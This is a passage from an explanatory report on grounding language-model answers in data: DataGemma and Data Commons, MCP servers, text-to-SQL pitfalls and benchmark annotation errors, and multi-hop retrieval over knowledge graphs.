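In the first method, retrieval interleaved generation (RIG), the model writes its answer from parametric knowledge and the software then looks up each figure. Suppose somebody asks how Spain's unemployment rate has changed since 2015. (All the figures in this example are invented.) An ordinary model might reply that the rate fell from 18% in 2015 to 13% in 2023, a modest drop. The trained model writes the same sentence with a database question beside each figure, roughly like this:

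```
Unemployment in Spain fell from
[DC("what was the unemployment rate in Spain in 2015?") --> "18%"] in 2015 to
[DC("what was the unemployment rate in Spain in 2023?") --> "13%"] in 2023,
a modest drop.
```

The software removes the two questions and sends them to Data Commons, which returns 20% and 12%. The software can then show these figures next to the model's own for comparison, or replace the model's figures with them and cite the source.

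To train the models to do this, the team collected about 400 answers containing statistics. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model, inserted the database questions, and people corrected them. For example, one question about extreme poverty left out the place, so someone added "around the world". The team then trained two Gemma models, with 7 billion and 27 billion weights, on the corrected answers.

This method's weakness is that the model chooses its words before the lookup. The retrieved figures change the drop from five points to eight, but the word "modest" stays. If Data Commons had returned a rise from 12% to 13%, the sentence would still describe a fall in unemployment. In one of the paper's sample answers, renewables supply "over 18.71 %" of the world's energy, though "over" usually goes with a round number. Claims without figures, such as one that China leads in solar power, are not looked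 up.

### Fetching the tables first

The second method is retrieval-augmented generation that retrieves tables instead of passages. A smaller model, trained on 635 examples, reads the user's question and uses a few fixed forms to list database questions that would help answer it. For a question about Spain, it might write "What is the unemployment rate in Spain?" and "How has the unemployment rate changed over time in Spain?"

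Data Commons returns a table of the rate by year. The software puts this table and the original question in Gemini 1.5 Pro's context. The model finds the rates for 2015 (20%) and 2023 (12%), subtracts, and reports a fall of eight percentage points.

This time the model has the figures before it writes, so it can fit its wording to them. But the context gets long, because a broad comparison may bring in several tables covering 50 US states or 194 countries over many years. The average input was 38,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and the longest was 348,000. The smaller model also has to guess which figures the answer will need without seeing the data.

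### Two kinds of accuracy

The team wrote 101 test questions, 96 of them about public statistics, and did most of the grading itself. For the first method, graders judged both the model's figure and the database's figure wherever Data Commons returned one:

| | 7 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Figures returned by Data Commons | 366 | 114 |
| Model's own figure correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
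| Data Commons figure correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Both correct | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The database was right far more often than the models, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage because the "before" figures came from the specially trained models. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that this training seemed to make models state more statistics, and they believe it made the smaller one more prone to hallucination.

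Automatically replacing every figure with the one from Data Commons would have corrected 55.5% of the smaller model's figures and made 2.7% wrong that had been right. For the larger model, it would have corrected 49.1% and made 7.0% wrong. The more figures a model gets right, the more automatic replacement can make wrong, which is a reason to show both the model's figure and the one from Data Commons.

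The second method scored much higher. The figures in its answers were accurate 98.6% of the time with the smaller question-writing model and 98.9% with the larger. Without the database, Gemini 1.5 Pro stated only 28 figures across the 101 questions, and 39% of them were accurate.

The first method's 58% is the share of returned figures that correctly answered the question, while that 99% measures faithfulness, the share that matched the fetched table. An answer that accurately copies a figure from the wrong table would still count as a match, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show that fetching tables first nearly eliminates errors.

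### Coverage, matching and inference

Data Commons often returned no data. In the first method, the two models wrote 793 and 407 database questions and got back 366 and 114 figures, or 46% and 28%. (The paper's text gives 23–24%, which does not match the counts in its tables.) The most common reason was a missing dataset, which accounted for 30% of the smaller model's questions and 37% of the larger one's. In the second method, only 24% and 29% of the 101 test questions led to an answer with figures from Data Commons.

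Software can easily detect these failures of coverage because the result is empty. Failures of matching, in which the database returns a real figure for the wrong variable, are much harder to detect. In the first method, 26.5% of the figures returned to the smaller model and 21.1% of those returned to the larger one were wrong because the interface had found something only somewhat related. This often happened because the closest data was missing.

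Suppose someone asks about youth unemployment in one Spanish province, but the database has only the rate for all adults there. A strict system would return nothing, while a lenient one would return the adult rate and cite its official source, making the wrong answer look well sourced. Figures for another year or place can mislead in the same way.

In the first method, about 7% of the returned figures came from the model generating the wrong database question. In the second, incomplete or incorrect database questions caused 40% of the failures to answer from the database with the smaller model and 31% with the larger. Giving the model a full list of the available variables when it generated these questions worked worse. Some questions had almost no relevant variables, while a broad one such as "healthiest countries" matched too many for the model to choose well.

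Readers may not notice these problems. Raters who knew nothing about Data Commons preferred the first method's answers to those of an untrained model 62% of the time for the smaller model and 76% for the larger, even though about two in five of the returned figures were wrong. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspect the raters simply liked answers with statistics in them.

Even the right figures can lead to a wrong conclusion. In the second method, graders also checked the inferences that Gemini 1.5 Pro drew from the tables:

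| Inferences | Smaller question writer | Larger question writer |
|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 82 | 123 |
| Correct | 71.9% | 76.4% |
| Incorrect | 6.1% | 19.5% |
| Not supported by the data | 22.0% | 4.1% |

One kind of incorrect inference was a top-five list that omitted a country that belonged in it. An unsupported inference was that a place had many young professionals and families because its median age was 35. In the Spanish example, the table supports an eight-point fall in unemployment but does not show that a labour reform caused it.

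The same model drew the inferences in both columns, so its ability does not explain why the incorrect share tripled while the unsupported share fell sharply. The fetched tables differed, and graders may also have distinguished "incorrect" from "unsupported" differently. The combined share varied less, at 28% and 24%, so roughly a quarter of the inferences were incorrect or unsupported even though nearly all the copied figures matched their tables.

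### The Model Context Protocol

DataGemma needed specially trained models, which current systems mostly avoid by using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Anthropic developed MCP (*Google adds MCP server to make Data Commons more AI accessible*), and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google later adopted it (Singh, 2025, *Google makes real-world data more accessible to AI*).

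The owner of a data source runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools, what each one does and the inputs it needs. An application passes this list to the model and relays the model's tool calls to the server. The US Government Publishing Office, which has its own MCP server, says in GovInfo's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* that this approach avoids the need to train a custom model, which is slow and expensive.

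Google released an MCP server for Data Commons in September 2025 (Shah, 2025, *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*). Sample requests include asking what health data exists for Africa and comparing life expectancy, inequality and economic growth across the BRICS countries (Data Commons, 2025). At first, users had to run the server on their own machines, which some high-security organisations could not do. Google began hosting it in February 2026 (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*).

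For the question about Spain, a model might first search for unemployment variables, read their descriptions, and then request the yearly values for one of them. This is closest to DataGemma's second method, since the model receives the figures before it writes the answer, but here it can also look at the first result and make another request. IT Brief Australia reports that Google has also added an interface that lets programs check which variables and dates exist before fetching any values. That should make it easier to distinguish a missing series from a badly worded request.

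Coverage is also growing. In September 2026 the United Nations launched a statistics site that runs on the Data Commons software and has nearly 44 million data points, according to the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *New UN system platform puts millions of data points at users’ fingertips* (2026). Models can access the site through MCP.

At the launch, UNICEF's chief statistician described a test of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on questions about world development, without access to the database. Their average accuracy was 21.2% over more than 133,000 answers, according to *ООН звертається до Google, щоб підготувати свої глобальні дані для агентів ШІ* (Сизов, 2026). About three in five answers gave no usable number. When UNICEF repeated the questions two days later, models that gave a number both times gave the same one only about half the time. The models included GPT-4o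 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

### Tests of the newer approach

There seem to be no published accuracy tests of the Data Commons server itself. The closest is a US government pilot of MCP servers for federal spending records and local health estimates, described in the U.S. Digital Corps' *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*. FedScoop reports that in the first tests, ChatGPT and Gemini answered 0% of the spending questions and 2.1% of the health questions correctly. With the servers, accuracy rose to 95% across both datasets. This is strong evidence that a well-made connection can solve retrieval for a known dataset, but it is little evidence about how well models choose among thousands of similar variables.

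The Urban Institute tested models on questions about education and work. According to a summary by Giving Compass, the models answered different questions from the ones asked, and pointing them to the right sources and tools did not improve the results.

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) helps explain how a model can fail even when it has the right source. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs that fetched figures directly from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, without an MCP server. The 30 tasks included calculating gaps between women's and men's unemployment rates, and the model attempted each task three times under every condition. Each task named the correct dataset, so the model only had to select the right part of it and process the figures.

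When the model received only the task, 27.8% of the answers were exactly right, and 39 of the 90 runs failed because the program selected the wrong categories. When Necula added a card describing the dataset's codes and units, 4 runs failed for that reason and 51.1% of the answers were exactly right. Allowing up to three tries raised the share of exact answers to 76.7%, whether or not the model received an error message.

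Retries mainly helped when a program had crashed or the test's safety checker had rejected it. A program that ran but returned the wrong number did not trigger a retry. Even in the two conditions with retries, 21% and 23% of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer without any warning. Several of these answers had the wrong unit, which is an easy mistake to make with a change in a rate. For example, a fall in unemployment from 20% to 12% can be described as a drop of eight percentage points or a 40% reduction.

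Scores also depend on how answers are graded. In an earlier run, Necula's instructions did not specify the format the grader required for rankings and units, and the score with error messages and retries was 23.4 points lower. Some apparent errors in the statistics were therefore only differences in formatting.

The best recent evidence on inference comes from *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026), which tested models that could fetch data and run code. Running code improved accuracy substantially over reasoning alone. Mathematica, the research organisation that published the study, reports that the models scored between 75% and 92% on descriptive tasks and differed even more on questions about cause and effect.

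## Company databases: turning questions into SQL

Eurostat publishes its tables for outsiders, with lists of codes and units. A company's database is usually much less tidy. It has grown for years around orders, invoices and payroll, and the person who knew why two columns are both called "status" may have left. Text-to-SQL is meant to let employees who can't write SQL get answers from such a database without waiting for an analyst.

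Models now write good SQL, even for complicated databases. But *Text to SQL* (Dave, 2026), by a database consultant, describes three companies that gave their business users text-to-SQL tools and quietly stopped using them within a few months. Dave thinks the hard part is knowing which table is the real one and what the user meant by a word. Three companies are only anecdotal evidence, but larger tests suggest the same.

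### From question to query

Suppose a shop has a table called `orders`, with one row per order:

| order_id | customer | shipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amir | 10 |
| 2 | Bella | 20 |
| 3 | Tomas | NULL |

NULL is SQL's marker for a missing value. A second table, `items`, has one row for each product in an order:

| order_id | product | category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | desk | furniture |
| 1 | chair | furniture |
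| 1 | lamp | lighting |
| 2 | shelf | furniture |
| 3 | bulb | lighting |

An employee asks, "How much did we charge for shipping on furniture orders?", meaning orders that include at least one piece of furniture. A typical system goes through these steps:

1. Read the schema. The software puts the names of the tables and columns in the model's context, usually with data types, descriptions and a few sample values.
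2. Link words to columns. "Shipping" matches `orders.shipping`, "furniture" is a value in `items.category`, and `order_id` connects the two tables. Developers call this schema linking. In a large database, the system first searches for the columns likely to matter and leaves out the rest.
3. Write the query.
4. Run it on the database.
5. Repair it. If the database returns an error, such as an unknown column name, the model reads the message and rewrites the query.

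*ReViSQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 leading systems whose developers had disclosed their designs. Nine had a separate step for schema linking, and seven repaired their queries. Seven generated several queries and chose among them, for example by a vote on the results. Extra steps can pass on mistakes. For example, if schema linking leaves out a column the query needs, the model cannot use it later.

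For the shipping question, a model might write this:

```
SELECT SUM(o.shipping)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN items AS i ON o.order_id = i.order_id
WHERE i.category = 'furniture';
```

The query runs without error and returns 40, but the shop charged only 30. The join pairs each order with each of its items, so Amir's order appears once for the desk and once for the chair, and the sum includes the 10 twice. A correct query uses the items only to choose the orders:

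```
SELECT SUM(shipping)
FROM orders
WHERE order_id IN
  (SELECT order_id FROM items WHERE category = 'furniture');
```

Keeping the join and writing `SUM(DISTINCT o.shipping)` returns the correct total of 30 here only because the two charges differ. If Bella had also paid 10, the query would add that amount once and return 10 instead of 20.

The repair step cannot catch the original mistake because the database reports no error. A vote doesn't help either if most of the candidate queries contain the same join. The employee sees only the number 40 and has no particular reason to doubt it.

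### Missing values in counts and averages

Tomas's order has no shipping charge on record. SQL handles such gaps by fixed rules, and these can change an answer without any warning:

| Expression | Result | What SQL does |
|---|---|---|
| `COUNT(*)` | 3 | counts every row |
| `COUNT(shipping)` | 2 | skips the NULL |
| `SUM(shipping)` | 30 | skips the NULL |
| `AVG(shipping)` | 15 | divides 30 by 2, not by 3 |

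Whether 15 is the right average depends on why Tomas's charge is missing. If he got free delivery, the shop's average charge was 10. If nobody has entered the charge yet, 15 is the average of the known charges, and the average for all three orders is unknown. Only somebody who knows the records can tell which it is, as with the Harbour library's missing Sunday hours.

Filters cause similar trouble. A comparison with NULL is neither true nor false, and SQL keeps only the rows for which a condition is true. One query for charges below 15 finds Amir's order, and another for charges of 15 or more finds Bella's. Tomas's order has a NULL charge, so the two queries together find only two of the three orders. A query for all orders except those with a charge of 10 also leaves his out.

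Some databases use an ordinary number such as 0 or −1 to mark a missing value. SQL then treats it as a real charge, so with −1 in Tomas's row the average would be 9.67. Missing rows can also distort an average. If five of a shop's ten customers placed two orders each and the rest placed none, the average is one order per customer. A query on the `orders` table alone will return two, because customers without orders do not appear there.

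### How BIRD and Spider 2.0 grade a query

Researchers mostly test text-to-SQL on two benchmarks. *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes one of them, BIRD, which has 12,751 questions on 95 databases from fields such as hockey and healthcare. Each item has a database, a question, a reference query written by a person and often a hint about what the data means. The values in the databases are often as messy as real-world data.

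The Spider 2.0 benchmark is closer to the database work of a large company. According to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, its databases often have over 1,000 columns, and a solution can take more than 100 lines of SQL. The most popular version, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 questions on data hosted by the cloud database company Snowflake.

The main measure is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the system's query returns the same result as the reference query. Comparing results is sensible because many different queries can correctly answer the same question, but it can still accept incorrect queries or reject correct ones.

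A wrong query can return the right result by luck. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a customer's average spending on book orders. One query averaged item prices instead of order totals, but got full marks because each of that customer's orders contained only one item. The shipping query above would pass in the same way on a database where no order had two pieces of furniture. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates many small test databases with duplicates and NULLs, and compares the model's query with the reference query on all of them.

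A correct query can also fail to match the expected answer. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that a request for a list of customers could reasonably return names, ID numbers or both, but most graders accept only one version. Graders also differ in how they treat row order and empty results, so two published scores may not be comparable.

### Scores in 2026

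Zhu and colleagues report that the top score on BIRD's leaderboard had reached 82% by late August 2026. The scores for individual models come from Google's comparison in The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, and the Spider scores come from XLANG Lab's leaderboard as of May 2026.

| Benchmark | System | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Data engineers and database students | 92.96% |
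| BIRD | Best entry, August 2026 | 82% |
| BIRD | Google's Gemini-SQL2 | 80.04% |
| BIRD | GPT-5.5 | about 72.8% |
| BIRD | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 70.9% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Native mini | 90.31% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | AT&T and RelationalAI | 86.28% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | ByteDance's ByteBrain-Agent | 84.10% |

The best scores are now higher on Spider 2.0 than on BIRD, although Spider 2.0 was meant to be harder. When Spider 2.0 was new, OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 21.3% of its tasks, compared with 73.0% on BIRD (Lei, 2025, *Spider 2.0*). Part of the rise since then must be real progress. But XLANG Lab has published the expected results for all the Spider 2.0 questions so that teams can grade themselves, while BIRD's test set is hidden. A team can therefore adjust its system to match Spider 2.0's published answers, some of which are wrong.

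Success on one benchmark also carries over poorly to the other. The larger ReViSQL model from March 2026 got 93.2% on a corrected set of BIRD questions but 55.6% on Spider 2.0-Snow. An older system, CHESS, did very well on a version of BIRD with corrected answers but scored 1.28% on Spider 2.0-Snow with GPT-4o.

### Errors in the reference answers

That correction was part of *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, an audit that Jin, Choi and colleagues first posted in January 2026. They checked 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from BIRD's development set, and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions that have public reference queries. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 first examined each item by running test queries on the database. Two of the researchers then independently checked every item it had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreement.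 They confirmed 83% of the agent's flags for BIRD. Finally, the team looked for similar errors in other questions on the same databases and added errors that an earlier audit of BIRD had found.

They found errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD items (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 Spider items (62.8%). The errors were of four kinds, and one item could have several:

| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
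|---|---|---|
| Query does not match the question | 77 | 37 |
| Query misreads the data or schema | 152 | 44 |
| Wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question | 78 | 18 |

In a typical mismatch between question and query, the query includes the end points of a range when the question excludes them. In one Spider item about the weather near a given point, the reference query swaps latitude and longitude.

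Misreadings of the data are the most common kind of error in both benchmarks. Four of the Spider reference queries contain the fault from the shipping example, in which a join or similar operation multiplies rows and the query doesn't remove the duplicates. In a BIRD database on California schools, one column distinguishes schools from school districts. The annotators had labelled it "unuseful", and several of their queries about schools leave it out. Another BIRD query is meant to find the slowest lap in a motor race but sorts the times as text, which puts a lap of 11 minutes before one of 2 minutes because "1" comes before "2".

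The clearest case of wrong subject knowledge is in a question about which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The hint says that grades 1 through 12 means K-12, and the reference query sorts the schools by the column "Enrollment (K-12)". But the K stands for kindergarten, so the column includes children the question leaves out. A system that follows the hint therefore uses the information it was given but answers a different question. If leaving out kindergarten changes which school ranks first, a system that does so correctly risks a score of zero.

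One medical question is ambiguous because it asks for the "doctor's diagnosis" when two tables have a diagnosis column. Seven Spider questions accept only answers with the quotation marks removed, a requirement missing from their wording.

To see how much annotation errors matter, Jin and colleagues took 100 random examples from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that contained them. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 hints, and in six cases they also altered the data so that a wrong query could no longer return the right answer by luck. They then used both the original and corrected versions to test all 16 open-source systems from the leaderboard that they could reproduce.

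Twelve systems improved and four got worse, with relative changes between −7% and +31%. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to a tie for first. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. The previous leader dropped to seventh, and the runner-up to eleventh.

The researchers measured the change in order with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for two identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, it is

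$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that system $i$ moves and $n$ is the number of systems. If each of 16 systems moved five places, the sum would be 16 × 25 = 400 and $r_s$ would be about 0.41. The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was fairly representative. Its correlation with the ranking on the corrected questions was only 0.32, which is too weak to rule out chance with 16 systems.

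The old scores therefore understated most of these systems' accuracy. On average, the corrections turned 16.4 answers per system from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, a net gain of about eight points. For CHESS, 12 answers became right when only the reference query changed, and in 5 of those the annotator had forgotten to exclude duplicates from the count. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) separately audited three benchmarks and traced over two-thirds of apparent failures to flawed reference answers.

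The best systems still got 19 of the 100 corrected questions wrong, and the corrections had removed ambiguities that a real employee's question would contain, so the audit does not show that text-to-SQL is nearly solved. It also does not establish a reliable new ranking, because a score near 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of about four points. The 16 systems date from August 2025 or earlier. XLANG Lab updated the Spider reference queries in October 2025, after the researchers had taken their copy, so the 62.8% figure applies to the earlier version.

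An error in an item doesn't always change the grade, either. About half the items had errors, but only about a quarter of each system's grades changed. This helps explain how the best systems can score above 80% on benchmarks with so many faulty items.

The errors also affect how models learn. Zhu and colleagues, a team that includes all four auditors, found errors in 61.1% of a sample of BIRD's training questions. The training queries often left out DISTINCT, the SQL keyword for counting each thing once, and models trained on them did the same. This omission accounted for 23% of the models' test failures. Models trained on 2,462 corrected examples were 8.2 to 13.9 points more accurate than those trained on the original BIRD data.

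In August 2026 the same team reported 92.97% for a newer model on the corrected BIRD Mini-Dev questions, using a vote among 16 attempts at $0.56 per question. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s at several times the cost. The team says its result exceeds the human score of 92.96%, but the difference is far smaller than one question in 498, and the human score comes from BIRD's original questions rather than the corrected ones.

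### Answers that went out of date

A correct reference answer can also become wrong after it is stored. BIRD's databases are fixed copies, but many of those in Spider 2.0-Snow are live, and their owners keep updating them. The stored answers reflect the data at the time they were created.

Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* examines 32 questions on which the company's system returned a different result from the stored one. The company attributed 28 of the mismatches to the benchmark and 4 to its own queries. In 20 of the 28, the data had changed or was no longer available. For instance, a count of users had gone from 465 to 467, and an index of house prices from 6.55 to 6.8. Some datasets keep only recent data, so the rows a question asks about had disappeared. Another 5 came from differences between Snowflake and BigQuery, the Google database for which people had written the original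 queries. In the remaining 3, the owner had withdrawn the data.

Emergence AI was judging its own system, so it had an interest in blaming the benchmark, but it lists the cause of every mismatch. The 28 questions are about 5% of the benchmark, which suggests that even a perfect system would score below 100% and that the same system's score could change from month to month. A system that had memorised the stored answers would not have this problem. Because Spider grades only results, a query with the answer typed into it can pass without using the data, and Emergence AI found one such case. Its revised benchmark drops 23 questions and tries to detect typed-in answers.

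In a company, people usually want the current number, so a query that returns 467 is correct. Testing such a system requires either a frozen copy of the data or reference queries that are rerun for each test.

### What hints and semantic layers add

BIRD's hints give some idea of how much a model gains from knowing what the data means. A hint might explain that a loan requires the account type "OWNER", which nobody could guess from the question. BIRD's older leaderboard lists several systems both with and without hints:

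| System | Without hints | With hints | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | 11.17% | 24.05% | 12.9 |
| Codex | 24.86% | 36.47% | 11.6 |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 26.77% | 39.30% | 12.5 |
| IBM's ExSL with granite-20b-code (2024) | 57.13% | 67.86% | 10.7 |

The gain is about the same for the best of these systems as for much weaker ones, which suggests that skill with SQL does not replace knowledge of the data. But these models are old, and the test is easier than real use. BIRD calls the hints "oracle knowledge" because they supply exactly the facts a particular question needs. A company's documentation is longer, and most of it is irrelevant to any one question.

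Models also disregard information in the prompt, which caused 24.2% of failures in a small analysis by Zhu and colleagues. In one case, a hint defined sodium-free recipes as those with sodium equal to 0, but the model's query used "less than 5". That threshold probably came from US food-labelling rules in the model's training data, which set the limit at 5 milligrams per serving. The team changed the training to require the model to turn each hint into an explicit condition and check its query against the list, and penalized it when it didn't.

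A semantic layer does for a whole database what a hint does for one question. It is a description, which somebody maintains, of what the tables and measures mean. For the shop, one entry might look like this:

```
measure: shipping_charged
meaning: amount billed to customers for delivery
table:   orders (one row per order)
formula: SUM(shipping)
missing: free delivery, treat as 0
```

With this entry, the model no longer has to write the sum. It specifies `shipping_charged` for orders that include furniture, and ordinary software writes the SQL. Because the entry records that `orders` has one row per order, the software can avoid the join that duplicates rows. The last line of the entry also determines whether the average charge is 10 or 15.

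The difficulty is that people have to write and update these entries, and Lian, Li and colleagues note in *CoeusBI* that most commercial products rely on this manual work. In their system for the Chinese search company Baidu, an agent prepares views, which are saved queries that behave like tables. Joins had made the model's SQL less accurate, and the views replace many of them. The model then describes the request in an intermediate form, and a fixed program turns that into SQL. Lian and colleagues report significantly better accuracy than existing methods on public and company data, and thousands of people at Baidu use the system every day. Because the system also changes how the model finds columns and handles follow-up questions, the overall gain does not show how much the views contribute.

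The same problem arises with AT&T and RelationalAI's system, which came second on Spider 2.0-Snow using a knowledge graph of the data. Necula's Eurostat test isolates the effect better, because the card describing a dataset's codes and units nearly doubled the share of exact answers on its own.

A mistake in a semantic layer can also affect many reports. BIRD's wrong K-12 hint affects only the questions it accompanies, but the same line in a company's semantic layer would affect every report on school enrolment, although correcting that line once would fix them all.

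### Ambiguous and unanswerable questions

Even "furniture orders" is ambiguous, and the correct query depends on what the person asking means by it. If it means orders that contain only furniture, Amir's order doesn't count because it includes the lamp, and the answer is 20 instead of 30. An accountant might want to divide Amir's charge equally among the three products and count only the two pieces of furniture, which gives 26.67.

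Emergence AI found 10 to 12 such points in the average Spider question, most often because several tables or columns fit the same word. One question is how many days passed between each visitor's first visit and first transaction, for visitors who bought something in February 2017. For a visitor who came on 30 January, returned on 2 February and bought something the next day, the answer is four days if January visits count and one day if they don't. The choice of time zone can shift the answer by another day.

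Employees would soon stop using a system that asked them about all 11 ambiguities in that question. It is better to settle the common ones in the semantic layer, show the chosen interpretation next to the answer, and ask only when two plausible interpretations give very different numbers.

Some questions have no answer in the database. The shop's tables contain nothing about refunds, so no query can find how much shipping the shop refunded. A model might still treat Tomas's missing charge as a refund and return a count of 1. The usual benchmarks encourage such answers because execution accuracy gives no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues criticised the same incentive in tests of factual knowledge.

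Alrashed and colleagues built two checks that let a system abstain when a query looks wrong. In the first, language models translate the finished SQL back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original question. The faulty shipping query might become "add the order's shipping charge for every furniture item", which is not what the employee asked. The second check runs the query on a tiny made-up database and compares the result with the answer the question should give. If the database contains one order of two chairs with a shipping charge of 10, the faulty query returns 20 instead of 10.

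The checks, which need neither a reference answer nor access to the real data, caught 64% of the errors made by a leading text-to-SQL system. When a check rejects a query, the employee learns that the query may be wrong and can rephrase the question or ask an analyst.

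## Knowledge graphs and questions that need several facts

Some questions need two or more facts in sequence, where each fact identifies what to look up next. To find the time zone of Apple's headquarters, a system must first find that they are in Cupertino, then look up Cupertino's time zone. Researchers call these multi-hop questions, where a hop is the step from one fact to the next. A SQL join can make a hop between tables designed to fit together. Knowledge graphs, which store facts as subject–relation–object triples, allow hops between any two linked facts, sometimes across millions of subjects.

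### Why one similarity search misses the second fact

A single similarity search may miss a fact it needs because the passage containing it has little in common with the question. Suppose that an embedding has just three entries, for how far a text concerns Apple, time zones and Cupertino. (Real embeddings have no such labels.) The question is then (1, 1, 0), and three passages compare with it as follows:

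| Passage | Embedding | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Apple has its headquarters in Cupertino | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Cupertino is on Pacific Time | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 |
| How to change the time zone on an Apple Watch | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The useless passage about watches comes first. In a real collection, hundreds of passages about Apple products could rank above the two that matter.

Once the system has found the city, it can search again for "Cupertino time zone", which has the embedding (0, 1, 1) and matches the right passage perfectly. The difficulty therefore comes from searching only once. A model can avoid it by searching repeatedly, though each extra search may retrieve the wrong passage.

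### Following links with Think-on-Graph

In a knowledge graph, the link from Apple to Cupertino is already there as a triple, so a program can follow it without comparing texts. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, let a language model choose which links to follow. Their system keeps up to three paths at a time and extends them for up to three rounds:

1. Find the start. The model picks out the entities that the question names, here Apple, and the software locates them in the graph.
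2. List the relations. The software fetches every relation attached to the current entities, such as founder, headquarters and chief executive.
3. Keep the most promising. The model compares the relations with the question and keeps the best three.
4. Move on. The software follows those relations to the entities at the other end, and the model again keeps the best three.
5. Test. The model reads the paths so far and judges whether they are enough to answer the question.
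6. Answer or continue. If they are enough, the model answers from them. If not, the system returns to step 2 with the new entities. After three rounds without success, the model answers from its parametric knowledge alone.

For the Apple question, the first round finds (Apple, headquarters, Cupertino). This triple does not include a time zone, so the second round starts from Cupertino, whose relations include "located in", "adjoins" and "time zone". The model keeps "time zone", and the software follows it to Pacific Standard Time. The path now contains the answer, and a reader can check both of its triples.

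All this choosing takes many calls to the model. With $N$ paths and $D$ rounds, the maximum is

$$2ND + D + 1$$

With $N$ paths, the model makes up to $2N$ selections (relations, then entities) and one test of the paths in each round, and it writes one answer at the end. Three paths and three rounds therefore take at most 22 calls. A variant that picks the entities at random needs at most 13.

On ComplexWebQuestions, a standard set of multi-hop questions, GPT-4 answered 46.0% correctly from memory and 67.6% or 69.5% with the graph, depending on the variant of the method. On WebQSP, where most questions need only one hop, its score rose from 67.3% to 82.6% with the graph. Much of the benefit depended on a language model choosing the links. When Sun and colleagues used BM25 or an embedding model instead, ChatGPT's score on ComplexWebQuestions dropped from 58.8% to about 51.5%.

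Discarding links early is risky, no matter how good the judge is. *Foresight-over-Graph* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which of a singer's songs won a particular award. The first round produces a list of songs, but the award is one step further on, so the system can't yet tell which song won. If there are 90 songs and the system keeps three, it has a 1 in 30 chance of keeping the right one, and it cannot recover a discarded song.

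Hong and colleagues' own system explores up to three steps out, dropping only triples that look clearly irrelevant, then passes information from the far end back towards the start before it chooses. With GPT-4, its answers included a correct one for 87.4% of ComplexWebQuestions, compared with 69.5% for Think-on-Graph. The comparison is slightly unfair because they trained their link scorer on examples of correct paths, while Think-on-Graph uses no training.

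### The same question in SPARQL

The alternative is to write the whole path as one query. In SPARQL, with readable names in place of the usual identifiers, the Apple question looks like this:

```
SELECT ?zone WHERE {
  :Apple  :headquarters  ?city .
  ?city   :timeZone      ?zone .
}
```

The words with question marks are blanks. The store searches for a city and a time zone that make both lines true, finds Cupertino and Pacific Standard Time, and returns the time zone. It checks every possible match, so it would check all 90 of the singer's songs against the award. It can also count and sort the results, which a search that follows three paths cannot do reliably.

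But the model has to know how the graph is organised before it writes the query. Think-on-Graph lets the model choose from a list of the relations that exist, whereas a SPARQL query has to name them in advance. The names are rarely obvious. For example, Wikidata, the free knowledge graph that volunteers edit, records a date of birth under the code P569. Models may also avoid long queries. In early trials for *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wedge, Stutter and colleagues, 2026), the agents tended to avoid writing graph queries of more than one hop. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and gave them to the model as tools, which also prevented a malicious user from getting the model to write a query for private data.

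### Answers with and without a graph

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash, 2026) also describes a system that mostly uses ready-made queries. The system runs on Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion weights. The model looks up each entity in Wikidata, chooses a match from a list of candidates, and requests the properties it needs. If these aren't enough, it can write its own SPARQL query or read the beginning of the entity's Wikipedia article.

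The test had 80 multi-hop questions. Three automatic graders compared the answers with reference texts and judged what share were factual:

| Grader | Model alone | With Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara's hallucination model | 38.75% | 77.5% |
| A language model as judge | 38.75% | 75% |
| AIMon's hallucination model | 32.5% | 60% |

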